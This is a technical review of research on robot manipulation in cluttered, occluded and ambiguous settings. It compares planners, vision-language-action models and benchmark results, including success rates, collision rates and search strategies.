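| X-VLA | 50% | 40% | 47% | 28% | 9% | 39% |

Clutter lowered each model's ordinary success rate by 9 to 13 percentage points and its collision-free success rate by 18 to 23 points. The gap between these declines was widest in the larger kitchen, which has a fridge and deep cabinets. There, π0.5's success rate fell only from 73% to 65%, but its collision-free rate fell from 64% to 39%. Almost all the additional collisions were with loose objects, while contact with furniture hardly changed. Some increase was inevitable because a clean scene has very few loose objects to hit.

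Longer tasks also led to more collisions. π0.5 collided in 19% of trials on single-skill tasks and 32% on chained ones. Successful trials with a collision made up 9% of all trials in both cases, so the whole increase came from failed trials. Li and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors that leave the robot in situations unlike its training, where it tends to fail both at the task and at avoiding obstacles.

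Six obstacles were enough to cause most of the harm. Between zero and six, collision-free success fell by 16 percentage points for π0.5 and 21 for X-VLA, and collisions roughly tripled. Between six and 15, success changed little and collisions rose gradually to 37% and 38%. This fits *Distracted Robot*, in which success levelled off after five distractors, although some of the same researchers worked on both studies. RoboPRO has no scenes with one to five obstacles, so much of the harm may appear with fewer than six. The models had trained on scenes with 6 to 15 obstacles, which might be why they performed about equally well across that range.

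### Training on cluttered scenes

Li and colleagues trained π0.5 on four sets of demonstrations and compared the results on 12 tasks of medium difficulty.

| Training scenes | Demonstrations | Success, clean | Success, cluttered | Collision-free success, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 8,000 | 71.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Cluttered only | 8,000 | 66.7% | 55.4% | 38.3% |
| Half of each | 8,000 | 77.9% | 50.2% | 36.0% |
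| Half of each | 16,000 | 78.7% | 51.3% | 33.7% |

A model trained only on clean scenes did very badly in clutter, but one trained only on cluttered scenes lost little performance in clean ones. Doubling the number of mixed demonstrations made almost no difference, so for this model the kind of scene mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. Even the best version completed well under half of the cluttered trials without a collision.

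Retraining also helped on real robots. Rasouli and colleagues first trained π0 on 42 demonstrations per skill with no distractors, and it succeeded in 47% of their test scenes. After they added 45 cluttered demonstrations per skill, success rose to 65%, and collision-free success rose from 33% to 48%. Failed grasps fell only from 29% to 23%. The researchers doubt that more data alone will solve the problem, because the gain was modest even in a controlled setting with a fixed range of distractors.

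Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose and Reorganize*, found a larger effect in a system that uses TAMP to choose and connect skills learned from demonstrations. In one real-world task, the robot had to hand over a cup, wipe it with a sponge and pack a screwdriver into its case. Adding four unrelated objects to the background cut success from 50% to zero. Training with five additional cluttered demonstrations per skill brought it back to 55%, which is effectively the same as 50% because each figure comes from 20 trials. Most failures occurred in difficult parts of the task, such as packing the screwdriver. A language-model planner that calls learned skills is likely to have the same weakness.

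### Changes of wording and changes of image

RoboPRO also tests whether other changes hurt the same models. The success rates below are for the 12 medium tasks, averaged over clean and cluttered scenes.

| VLA | No change | New objects or materials | Altered images | Altered wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 65% | 69% | 58% |
| π0 | 50% | 49% | 53% | 44% |
| X-VLA | 41% | 41% | 44% | 33% |

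The reworded instructions include irrelevant background, mention other objects, describe the target indirectly, place the request inside an explanation, or add polite phrases. "Put the apple on the plate" might become a request to look at both fruits and place the red one on the plate while leaving the banana where it is. All five kinds of rewording lowered π0.5's success rate. Rewording also raised collision rates by up to 5 percentage points, presumably because a robot that has misidentified its target reaches through the wrong part of the scene.

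The image changes were new lighting, slight blur and a jitter of up to five pixels. Success rose slightly under these changes, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to chance. They conclude that perturbations do far less harm than clutter, since the average loss across all perturbations was only 2 points. But the average obscures the effect of wording changes, which lowered π0.5's success by 7 points, close to the 9 points it lost to clutter across all 80 tasks.

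In LIBERO-Plus, by contrast, moving the camera hurt performance much more than rewording the instruction, but many models there largely ignore the instruction. RoboPRO never moves the camera, and its blur is mild. Whether changes to wording or to images do more harm therefore depends heavily on the benchmark.

### A planning problem that grows with every object

Clutter slows a conventional planner even when its model of the scene is correct, because each object in the way is something it may have to move, which requires finding a grasp, a resting place and a collision-free path. Chen and colleagues measured this slowdown on a simulated task in which two arms fit a peg into a hole. Their system took an average of 9 seconds to find its first plan with no obstacles, 35 seconds with one, 55 with two and 146 with three. Each average covers ten trials, and with three obstacles the standard deviation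 was 190 seconds, so some searches took far longer than others.

The system detects blocked paths by replaying the demonstrations of a skill and recording the space that the arms and objects sweep through. If a movable object is within 3 cm of that space, the planner cannot use the skill until the robot has moved the object. In 20 simulated trials with a pole in the way, the robot moved the pole and fitted the peg in 70%, compared with 100% when nothing was in the way. It failed mainly because incomplete depth images led to unexpected collisions. Of 57 obstacle positions that the 3 cm check rejected, 17 would have been safe.

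A language-model planner can more easily overlook an object when it is given a longer list. In *Just-In-Time Scene Graph Growth*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-9B to plan for the request "pack my eyeglasses for travel". Given all 18 objects in an office cubicle, the model planned only to put the glasses in their case. It also planned to put the case in the backpack when the list contained just the glasses, the case and the backpack.

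A repeat of the comparison covered 25 tasks and 1,194 requests, with up to 15 irrelevant objects added to the list. The planner included objects that the instruction named 98.5% of the time without the extra objects and 98.1% of the time with 15 of them. For objects that the instruction only implied, such as the backpack, the rate fell from 68.1% to 56.3%. The test used no camera or robot arm, so this loss comes from planning alone. The model is fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

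### Pruning the scene before planning

If extra objects cause the trouble, one remedy is to remove them from what the robot considers. Liao, Holladay and colleagues (2026), in *LENS*, put a vision-language model in front of an existing planner or controller to do this. The method works as follows:

1. The vision-language model, GPT-4o in their tests, receives the task and a description or picture of the scene.
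2. It returns the objects that matter and groups any that the robot can treat as one, such as a tray and the blocks on it.
3. Software removes the other objects from the scene description (pruning) and joins each group into a single object (merging).
4. The planner or controller attempts the task with this simplified scene.
5. If it reports an error or runs out of time, the model receives its previous answer with a note that it failed, and chooses again.

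Liao and colleagues tried LENS with three kinds of system. The first was a task and motion planning (TAMP) system, built on PDDLStream, that had to move blocks on tables. Objects that LENS pruned stayed in the collision checks, but the planner could no longer move them. LENS made little difference when there were few objects. On heavily cluttered tables, the planner often reached its 120-second limit without LENS, and LENS raised the success rate, measured over 50 trials.

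The contact-based controller computes each movement from a physical model of how the robot and objects push against one another. It had to push a block shaped like the letter G to a target position among other letters. The controller alone took around 1,000 seconds on average with six objects and more than 4,000 with seven. With LENS, it took between about 40 and 135 seconds at every level of clutter. It succeeded in 39 of 45 trials with LENS and 17 of 30 without. Since there were five trials for each number of objects, these totals suggest that the controller alone was not tested in the most crowded scenes.

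For the VLA, LENS paints irrelevant objects out of the image and does not query again after a failure. In 100 simulated trials per condition, adding extra bowls to LIBERO's Spatial tasks, in which the robot has to pick the right bowl by its position, cut π0.5's success from 85% to 50%. LENS raised it to 69%. The simulator supplied exact object outlines, which a real robot would not have. On a real arm with ordinary detection software, π0.5 picked up the requested toy fruit in 18 of 40 trials with LENS and 2 of 40 without.

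### When pruning removes something that mattered

Distance from the target is a poor guide to which objects a robot can ignore. In one of Liao and colleagues' task and motion planning (TAMP) scenes, a simple rule kept only the objects nearest the target, so it excluded a block that was further away but obstructed the robot's approach. The planner could not move excluded objects, so it had no way to reach the target. The vision-language model kept the block, along with some irrelevant objects.

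The model also makes mistakes. A real robot pushing blocks with LENS reached 80% success, but the successes were spread over three rounds of pruning. The researchers infer that the first selection sometimes left out an object that mattered and that a later one restored it. This correction only works if the software detects that the robot has failed. If the bottle is painted out of the image given to a VLA, the robot may swing its arm into the real bottle, and Liao and colleagues do not report collisions.

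A language model asked to prune a scene could also discard objects that the task needs. Even with no irrelevant objects in the list, Chang and colleagues' planner left out almost a third of the objects that a task implied but did not name. If the pruning model made the same mistake, objects such as the backpack would be missing from the planner's list.

*An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (Sakçak and Verdoja, 2026) states exactly when a simplified scene is good enough. Each action must have a single predictable result in the simplified scene, and the scene must contain enough information to define the task. Suppose pruning removes a kettle standing in front of a mug. The simplified scene looks the same whether or not the kettle is there, but grasping the mug works only if the kettle is absent. This breaks the first condition, so the robot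 can't rely on the plan.

LENS does not check such conditions, and a test that takes less compute may miss the problem. *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026) describes a method in which a language model deletes objects and actions from PDDL files and a program checks that the reduced problem still has a solution. That solution may not be valid for the original problem. For example, if the model deletes the kettle, the planner can find a plan that works for a table without the kettle but may fail when the kettle is there.

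### Clearing objects out of the way

Another approach is to keep the obstructing objects in view and move them. *CLARO* (Kim, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model planner with four tools, which describe the scene, locate a named object, grasp and push. The planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chooses one tool at a time, sees the new scene and keeps a record of what it has tried. If a sugar box blocks its grasp of a soup can, it can push the box aside and try again.

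Kim and colleagues tested CLARO in 600 simulated scenes with 15 objects each and allowed ten grasps or pushes per scene. They called a scene high-clutter if less than 40% of the target was visible. CLARO retrieved the target in 89.5% of low-clutter and 88.6% of high-clutter scenes. The retrieval rate of OWG, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, fell from 83.3% to 76.3%.

CLARO stayed steady largely because it could push objects and react to results. High-clutter success fell to 60.0% without the push tool, 56.6% without replanning after each action, and 52.9% without memory of earlier steps. A written record of past results was much more useful than old images, with success at 80.4% using only text and 61.7% using only images. The method takes time and money, with about 35 model calls and $0.13 per high-clutter scene.

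On a real robot arm, CLARO succeeded in 97.5% of 40 low-clutter trials and 80.0% of 40 high-clutter trials. Of the 51 errors that contributed to failed runs, 22 involved grasping, 19 pushing and 10 finding the object's outline.

These success rates include runs in which the robot hit other objects. In successful high-clutter runs, CLARO displaced about 6.6 other objects on average, since one push often shifts several. RoboPRO would count most of those movements as collisions, although CLARO works by pushing objects. Pushing a box of sugar is harmless, but CLARO has no rule against pushing something fragile, such as a wine glass.

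### Objects that move during the task

Clutter can also change while the robot is working. In *LangPert*, Yin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied a language-model planner for a simulated arm that sorts, packs and stacks objects. They added, removed or moved something during each task. After every skill, a vision-language model uses images from two cameras to check whether the skill succeeded and whether anything else changed. If anything else has changed, the planner determines whether the task is still possible, whether its earlier progress has survived and which later steps to change.

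The table gives success rates over 100 trials per condition on the hardest task, building a pyramid of coloured blocks. The version of Inner Monologue tested here received the same camera reports as LangPert but did not go through the three questions. SayCan received no feedback.

| Condition | SayCan | Inner Monologue | LangPert | LangPert with perfect reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.0% | 75.4% | 76.8% | 78.2% |
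| Interfering object added | 17.0% | 67.5% | 71.3% | 76.1% |
| Objects moved | 12.0% | 55.8% | 64.6% | 77.8% |
| Objects moved and skills sometimes fail | 9.0% | 51.7% | 61.2% | 76.8% |

Moving the objects hardly affected LangPert when it received perfect reports of the scene, so most of its performance loss on this task came from errors in the vision-language model's reports rather than from how the planner responded. Yin and colleagues had trained that model on the same types of change, and it did worse on unfamiliar types that required counting or precise spatial judgement.

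When an object disappeared, the planner was supposed to alert the user only if the task needed that object. Over the four tasks, LangPert raised an alert in 364 of the 400 cases where the object was needed and in 49 of the 400 where it wasn't. Inner Monologue did so in 259 and 261 cases respectively, so its alerts didn't help the user tell whether the missing object mattered.

LangPert's tests were all in simulation, but Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on real robot arms with their TAMP system. An operator moved the target away just before the robot reached it, so the robot had to look again and replan. It still completed 9 of 10 object transfers resembling a cup handover and all 10 cup-wiping trials, but only 5 of 10 screwdriver-packing trials, compared with 80% without interference.

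## Occluded and hidden objects

In a cluttered scene, the robot's cameras may still show everything the task needs, as when a mug stands in plain view among a dozen bottles and the robot has to recognise and reach it. If the mug is behind a kettle or in a closed drawer, the robot has to search for it, for instance by moving its camera, pushing the kettle aside or opening the drawer. It also has to remember which places it has ruled out and decide when it knows enough to grasp something or give up.

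*ET-Plan-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early test of language-model planners in simulated homes, found that occlusion had a modest effect. GPT-4, which searched for objects by calling skills, found 79% of ordinary targets and 72% of small ones, which larger objects often hide. When it also received a map of the large furniture, it found 91% of the ordinary targets. GPT-4 is long out of date, and objects are hidden much more thoroughly in later tests.

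### Belief and the partially observable decision process

A robot can track its search with a belief, which is a probability for each place the object might be. Suppose a robot looking for a mug starts with the probabilities in the first column below and looks behind the kettle. Its camera detects a mug there 80% of the time when there is one, but this time it detects none.

| Place | Belief before looking | Belief after seeing nothing |
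|---|---|---|
| Behind the kettle | 50% | 17% |
| In the drawer | 30% | 50% |
| In the cupboard | 20% | 33% |

To get the second column, the robot multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing nothing if the mug were in that place (0.2, 1 and 1), then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The drawer is now the best place to try. There is still a 17% chance that the mug is behind the kettle, so the robot can return there if the other places are empty.

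The standard model of such a problem is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *POMDP-based object search with growing state space and hybrid action domain*, define it by eight parts: the possible states of the world, the robot's actions, the observations it can receive, the probability T of each state following from an action, the probability Z of each observation, a reward, a starting belief, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is:

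b′(s′) ∝ Z(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum runs over all the states s that the world might have been in. A solution specifies, for every belief, the action with the highest expected total reward. Opening a drawer may earn no reward in itself, but a planner can still choose it because of what the robot might learn. Exact solutions can be computed only for small problems, so practical systems either simulate a sample of possible futures or look only one step ahead.

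Chen and colleagues built a solver of the first kind and compared it with two language-model planners, SayPlan and MoMa-LLM, both running GPT-5. A simulated robot had up to 50 steps to find a snack box and could remove objects that hid it. The version of MoMa-LLM below also received the objects' positions and sizes. The greedy method uses no language model and looks one step ahead.

| Scene | SayPlan | MoMa-LLM | Greedy method | POMDP solver |
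|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 loosely placed objects | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 objects, target hidden | 90% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 objects, target covered | 10% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 objects | 0% | 10% | 60% | 95% |

The table probably overstates the benefit of planning with a belief. The greedy method and the solver shared a trained network that predicts which camera positions are useful, while the language-model planners chose views in a simpler way. That network may account for much of the solver's lead over them. The gap between 60% and 95% in the last row is better evidence for planning several steps ahead, although it comes from only 10 trials of the greedy method and 20 of the solver. On a real robot, the solver's system found and retrieved a bottle in 6 of 20 trials. The researchers attribute the other 14 to skills that failed because of hardware, communication or perception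 problems.

### RoboQuest and missing evidence

General models that control a robot directly usually have no explicit belief state. In RoboQuest, they keep the full text of their earlier reasoning and the images from their last two observations. In each of the benchmark's ten tasks, set in simulated kitchens, the robot starts without some information it needs. The search tasks involve finding objects in cupboards, behind locks or in a dark room with a lamp. The inspection tasks may require tipping a mug to read the label underneath. The testing tasks require experiments, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one out.

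An episode counts as a success only if the robot presses a physical button when every goal condition holds. The first press ends the episode, so the model has to judge when it has finished. Liu and colleagues ran each of five models 50 times on each task, with a limit of 200 decisions per episode.

| Model | Success, all ten tasks | Success without the easiest task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.2% | 15.1% |
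| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 12.2% | 5.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The easiest task is a puzzle box, which Astra opened and emptied in 96% of episodes by sliding its bolts in the right order. The hardest are searches of a lit kitchen and a dark kitchen, where all five models together succeeded once in 500 episodes. A version of the VLA π0.5, trained on 500 demonstrations of each task, succeeded in 2% of puzzle-box episodes and in no episodes of the other tasks. It has no memory of earlier images, so it cannot track which cupboards it has already opened. These results are from October 2026, and newer models may do better.

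Four of the tasks vary how well the robot can see the objects at the start. The table gives success rates for the three strongest models.

| Model | All objects in view | An object out of view | An object under a cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.8% | 16.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.3% | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.0% | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| All three | 19.7% | 9.7% | 12.0% |

Success is low even in the first column because these objects still have hidden properties, such as a label on the underside. Astra did better with covered objects than with objects out of view, perhaps because a cover is an obvious thing to lift. But each model had only 200 episodes across the three levels, so that difference could be due to chance.

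To find out whether the models lacked the physical skills, Liu and colleagues tested eight skills separately and supplied any hidden information. Astra succeeded in 80% of these trials, Opus in 81% and Sol in 72%. All three turned over a cube every time, but they opened a drawer or cabinet in only 30% to 60% of trials. In the full search tasks, they opened 75% to 90% of the target-holding compartments they tried to open. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to handle the controls by then. The models also had more time in the full tasks, since the separate tests ended after 50 decisions.

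A program then traced each unmet requirement in a failed episode to the first error that the robot never repaired.

| First unrepaired error | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 43% | 43% | 46% |
| Wrong decision despite the evidence | 23% | 31% | 25% |
| Failed physical action | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| Unrepaired side effect | 13% | 7% | 12% |

Evidence was missing when, for example, the robot never opened the drawer containing its target. The robot had usually seen the drawer, as unopened hiding places typically appeared in five or more of its observations. Hiding places that never came into view accounted for only 1% to 2% of failures. The models also acted on too little evidence. In the parcel task, they put 71% to 84% of their wrongly chosen parcels in the answer box before the weighings could have shown whether those parcels were odd.

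When Liu and colleagues compared the three visibility levels, hiding objects mainly increased missing evidence and did not increase physical failures or side effects. This supports their conclusion that exploration is the main weakness, but fixing it would not turn 43% of Astra's failures into successes. A robot that never opens a drawer cannot drop what is inside, so some of those episodes would have failed later for another reason.

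A robot can also do damage while looking for information. In the mug task, tipping a mug to read its label spills two balls that the robot has to return. Each scene included an empty bowl that could have held them, but the models used it in only 2 to 8 of their 50 episodes. Across the benchmark, 4 of 38 attempts to recover a loose ball succeeded.

### Combining geometry and common sense

A robot can search more systematically if it keeps an explicit estimate of where the target might be. *Knowing Where to Look* (Agarwal, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents SSF (spatial-semantic fusion), a system that divides a room into small cells and estimates the probability that each one contains part of the target. A depth camera shows which cells are empty, solid or hidden. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, estimates how likely each visible object is to contain or conceal the target.

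SSF stores probabilities as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. This form is convenient because log-odds from independent sources add up. For cell i:

Bᵢ = Gᵢ + Sᵢ − Pᵢ

Here Gᵢ comes from the geometry, Sᵢ comes from the vision-language model, and Pᵢ is the prior log-odds, which SSF sets to zero. Gᵢ has four possible values.

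| State of the cell | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Seen to be empty | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| Seen to contain something else | −4.00 | 1.8% |
| Unexplored | −2.20 | 10% |
| Hidden behind or inside something | −0.85 | 30% |

Suppose the robot is looking for duct tape and sees a closed drawer under some office supplies. If the model gives the drawer a 70% chance of holding the tape, its contribution is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. The total for a cell inside the drawer is then −0.85 + 0.85 = 0, or a probability of 50%. If the model gives the same answer from a clearly different viewpoint, SSF adds another 0.85 and the probability rises to 70%. SSF ignores nearly identical views to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

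The robot then has to choose what to do. SSF lists possible actions, each of which is either looking from a new position or opening a container, and predicts which unseen cells each action a would reveal. It adds up the probabilities of those cells and chooses the action with the highest sum:

M(a) = Σ σ(Bᵢ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ converts log-odds back to probabilities. The sum is not the chance of finding the object, because SSF does not require the c cells' probabilities to add up to 1. A large region can therefore outscore a smaller one through size alone. A view of 1,000 unexplored cells at 10% scores 100, while opening a drawer with 150 cells at 50% scores 75.

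Agarwal and colleagues tested SSF on a real two-armed robot in an office with a snack area. They compared it with a search that used only geometry and with a language-model planner that worked from a graph of the objects detected so far. All three methods used the same perception and skills and had 15 minutes per trial.

| Where the target was | SSF | Geometry only | Language-model planner |
|---|---|---|---|
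| In plain sight | 4/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| Among similar objects | 4/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| In a closed container | 4/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| On the floor | 2/4 | 0/4 | 1/4 |
| Total | 14/16 | 8/16 | 7/16 |

Objects "in plain sight" were uncovered, but the robot could start out facing away from them. The language-model planner could miss these objects because it tended to investigate things it had already detected rather than explore unseen space. In a search for a book, the robot started out facing the kitchen, opened the snack drawer and a cabinet, inspected both tables and ran out of time before reaching the bookshelf. The robot could also pick up the wrong object because the detector sometimes mislabelled things from a distance, for example calling an orange textbook a snack box.

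The geometry-only search had the opposite problem, exploring the largest hidden spaces first, whatever it was looking for. In the duct tape task, it opened a cabinet and the wrong drawer before time ran out. SSF looked towards the unexplored office twice, then opened the correct drawer.

Both of SSF's failures involved a glue bottle on the floor beside the office drawer. The bottle lay in a small hidden space that overlapped no known object, so the vision-language model added nothing to its probability, and actions that revealed larger regions kept scoring higher. Four trials per setting are too few to show precisely where SSF helps most, but its overall lead suggests that a language model's common sense is more useful when the robot also tracks the space it has not seen.

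*Imagine-TAMP* (2026) also uses a vision-language model to guide a search. The model can rank the objects most likely to conceal the target, and the system scores the top three 1.0, 0.1 and 0.05. A wrong guess delays the search but does not rule out the true location, because each failed look lowers the system's belief that the target is in the favoured place. This is safer than pruning the scene, which can remove an object the planner needs.

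### Planning with a guess at the hidden scene

Finding an object is only part of the problem if other hidden objects block the way to it. Raj and Xiao (2026), in *SCOUT*, describe a system that reconstructs the hidden part of a crowded shelf and plans with the result:

1. A trained network takes up to five images from the front of the shelf. It estimates the position and size of each visible object and guesses at hidden ones, giving each a probability of existing.
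2. Software works out which objects block the target and where there is free space.
3. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggests which objects to move and in which direction.
4. A search compares sequences of moves, using a second trained network to predict where the objects would end up.
5. The system makes the first move of the best sequence and searches again, for up to 12 moves.

In the main simulated test, SCOUT saw the shelf only at the start and then relied on its own predictions. It succeeded in 80.8% of runs, compared with 72.8% for the strongest alternative and 55.5% for π0.5. These margins are hard to interpret because the strongest alternative was SCOUT itself with a different network for predicting movements, and π0.5 had to convert its usual continuous movements into SCOUT's four permitted moves. Tests that change one part of the system at a time are more informative.

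| Version of SCOUT | Success |
|---|---|
| Standard | 80.8% |
| One starting image | 69.7% |
| Moves suggested by geometric rules alone | 74.6% |
| New images after every move | 86.3% |
| True object positions and sizes at the start | 87.8% |

The language model raised success by about 6 percentage points over geometric rules alone. Taking new images after every move helped by about as much and almost matched having perfect information at the start, but it increased the time per episode from 10.4 to 24.2 seconds. The main benefit of the new images was fewer errors about the hidden scene, such as missing an obstacle or overestimating the free space. These errors caused failures in 7.6% of runs with the starting images alone and 3.3% with new images.

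In a separate test of reconstruction, the network found only 72.6% of hidden objects from several images and 58.9% from a single image. On a real four-legged robot with an arm, SCOUT succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. The causes of failure included a slipping gripper, physically impossible moves and reconstructions spoiled by glare.

### VLAs and partly hidden objects

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, measured how VLAs perform when objects they need for a task are partly hidden. They placed an extra object between the main camera and the object to move, its destination, or both. They kept only scenes where the target remained slightly visible and the original demonstration still worked, which left 2,000 scenes where the task was still possible.

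The table gives success rates for five VLAs that used the main camera without a wrist camera.

| VLA | Original LIBERO | All occluded scenes | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |
| π0 | 89.3% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 67.5% | 13.4% |
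| π0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |

The losses ranged from 31 to 52 percentage points. Hiding the destination did much less harm than hiding the object to be moved, probably because a grasp has to be precise, while a robot can often put something in a basket without knowing exactly where the basket is.

Some of the loss may come from distraction, since the original scenes do not contain the extra object. But distraction alone would not explain why success generally fell further as the extra object hid more of the target. The "light" occlusion label covers the least occluded quarter of scenes in each group, which in one group includes even targets that are almost 60% hidden. The "heavy" label starts at 80% to 89% hidden, depending on the group.

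Adding a wrist camera raised the models' success rates by 2 to 8 percentage points in the original scenes and by 22 to 46 points in the occluded ones. A VLA that does badly in the occluded scenes might therefore do much better on a robot with a second camera.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to generate the missing wrist image from the main one and use both to choose its movements. It succeeded in 65.1% of occluded scenes, about 8 percentage points more than UniVLA, the best of the other models. With a real wrist image instead of the generated one, it reached 74.0%. The generated image is only a guess based on training and may be wrong if the main camera shows almost nothing of the target, whereas opening a drawer or moving a camera provides new evidence.

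### Deciding not to grasp

Sometimes the target object is absent, and the robot should stop without grasping anything. *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can do this, which the paper calls deferring. The system assigns a probability to each object the robot has seen, to the target being present but not yet found, and to the target being absent. When the robot can see some objects at the start, the last two probabilities are about 33% and 19%.

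After each view, a vision-language model answers questions about each object's colour, shape and markings, and whether it is inside a particular container. The system updates its belief based on how often the model gave such answers about targets and about other objects in earlier runs. If removing a cover reveals new objects, the system assigns them 9/14 of the probability that the target was present but unseen.

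The robot may grasp only if exactly one suitable object has a probability of at least 6.3% and the arm can reach it safely. Koh and colleagues set this threshold from 20 calibration runs. To choose between actions, the planner assigns a penalty of about 1 to a wrong grasp, 0.8 to deferring when the target is present, 0.16 to removing a cover and about 0.005 to moving the camera. Gathering more evidence therefore usually carries a much smaller penalty than making a mistake. The robot may defer only when it has no way left to look or when the target's absence is the only plausible explanation left.

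The table shows successes in simulation, with five trials per situation. IntroPlan is an earlier planning method that the researchers adapted to the same robot.

| Method | Visible | Partly hidden | Covered | Similar objects | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 19/25 |
| No memory between views | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 18/25 |
| No deferring | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 13/25 |
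| No deferring or grasp threshold | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 17/25 |
| IntroPlan | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 12/25 |

Without the option to defer, the robot necessarily failed every trial with an absent target, because deferring was the only correct response. An overly cautious method can easily score well on those trials. Another method in the comparison deferred correctly in all five but succeeded in only 1 of the 19 trials where the target was present.

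The full system may also have succeeded less often because it was cautious. When the target was present, it succeeded in 14 of 20 trials, while the version without deferring or the grasp threshold succeeded in 17 of 20. Removing the threshold alone changed nothing. Memory between views seems to have helped with partly hidden targets, but two simplified versions of the system scored 20 and 21 out of 25. The study is too small to show which parts are worth keeping.

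A robot can correctly defer without establishing that the object is absent. It often defers because it has run out of ways to look, and seeing only other objects supports "absent" and "present but unseen" equally.

On a real arm, the system succeeded in all five trials in each of four ordinary situations, including a covered container and an absent target. It also recovered in all five trials where the software falsely reported a failed grasp. When the software instead reported that a camera movement had failed, the robot deferred in all five trials even though the target was there. The system lets the robot use each way of looking only once per episode, which may be why it didn't try that view again.

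## Ambiguous and vague instructions

A robot can detect every object in a kitchen and still fail to identify the one a person wants. Requests can be unclear in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

| Kind of request | Kitchen example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid readings | "Bring me a soda", when the person would be happy with either the Coke or the Sprite on the table | Act: bring either one |
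| Vague, but clear from context | "Put the heated one in the sink", after a conversation about a potato | Infer: it means the potato |
| Missing information | "Pour the coffee into a mug", when there are two mugs and the person wants a particular one | Ask which mug |

The first and third kinds can look the same to a robot, because they differ only in whether the person minds which object it picks. Researchers disagree about when a robot should ask. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) expect it to ask when someone asks for "a mug" and the kitchen has a ceramic one and a glass one. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) reused tasks from the same dataset but left out choices between interchangeable tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one. A robot's score for asking therefore depends partly on which choices the benchmark treats as needing a question.

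Most of RoboPRO's reworded instructions are of the second kind because they still identify the target. The tests below also use ordinary unclear speech rather than wording chosen to make a robot fail.

### Vague references in conversation

Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, tested whether language-model planners in a household simulator can work out what people mean by "it" or "the heated one". They took six types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and had a language model turn each task into a conversation ending in a request. They then varied the wording at three levels:

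- **Explicit:** the conversation and the request both name the objects.
- **Mixed:** the request is vague, but the conversation names the objects.
- **Implicit:** almost every reference is vague, and only the first one in the conversation names its object.

The conversation also came in three versions. The standard version contains everything relevant to the task. The noisy version repeatedly mentions a person or brand whose name sounds like an object, such as "Mrs. Rose". The short version has the same noise and leaves out some of the useful phrases. The combinations give nine conditions and 2,700 examples, from which the researchers drew 1,000 tasks for testing.

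The table gives success rates with the standard conversation for three of the six language models.

| Language model | Explicit | Mixed | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 30.1% | 22.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 27.0% | 19.8% | 14.7% |

The Llama figures come from a version of SayCan in which the language model itself judges whether a skill is feasible. Three other planning frameworks showed the same downward trend, including LLM+P, which plans from a PDDL translation of the request and usually scored lower than SayCan.

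In the largest drop in success rate that Jiang and colleagues report, 36.9 percentage points, vague wording accounts for 29.5 points and a short conversation before the request accounts for the other 7.4. Llama succeeded in 57.7% of tasks when it received only an explicit request, 50.3% when the conversation came first, and 20.8% when the request was also vague.

Most of the additional failures came from overlooking or misidentifying the object. With the standard conversation, these errors rose from 22.6% of Llama's runs at the explicit level to 53.9% at the implicit level. Other planning errors fell from 30.5% to 24.0%, but this doesn't mean that planning improved, because a run counted as an object error cannot also count as another kind of failure.

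The proposed remedy, task-oriented context cognition (TOCC), has the language model use the conversation to rewrite the request in clear, specific words before planning. The planner then works from the new version. The table shows TOCC's effect on Llama, again with the standard conversation.

| What the planner received | Explicit | Mixed | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and request | 46.9% | 30.1% | 22.1% |
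| Request rewritten by TOCC | 59.0% | 33.6% | 29.3% |
| Original request only | 57.7% | 13.1% | 9.4% |

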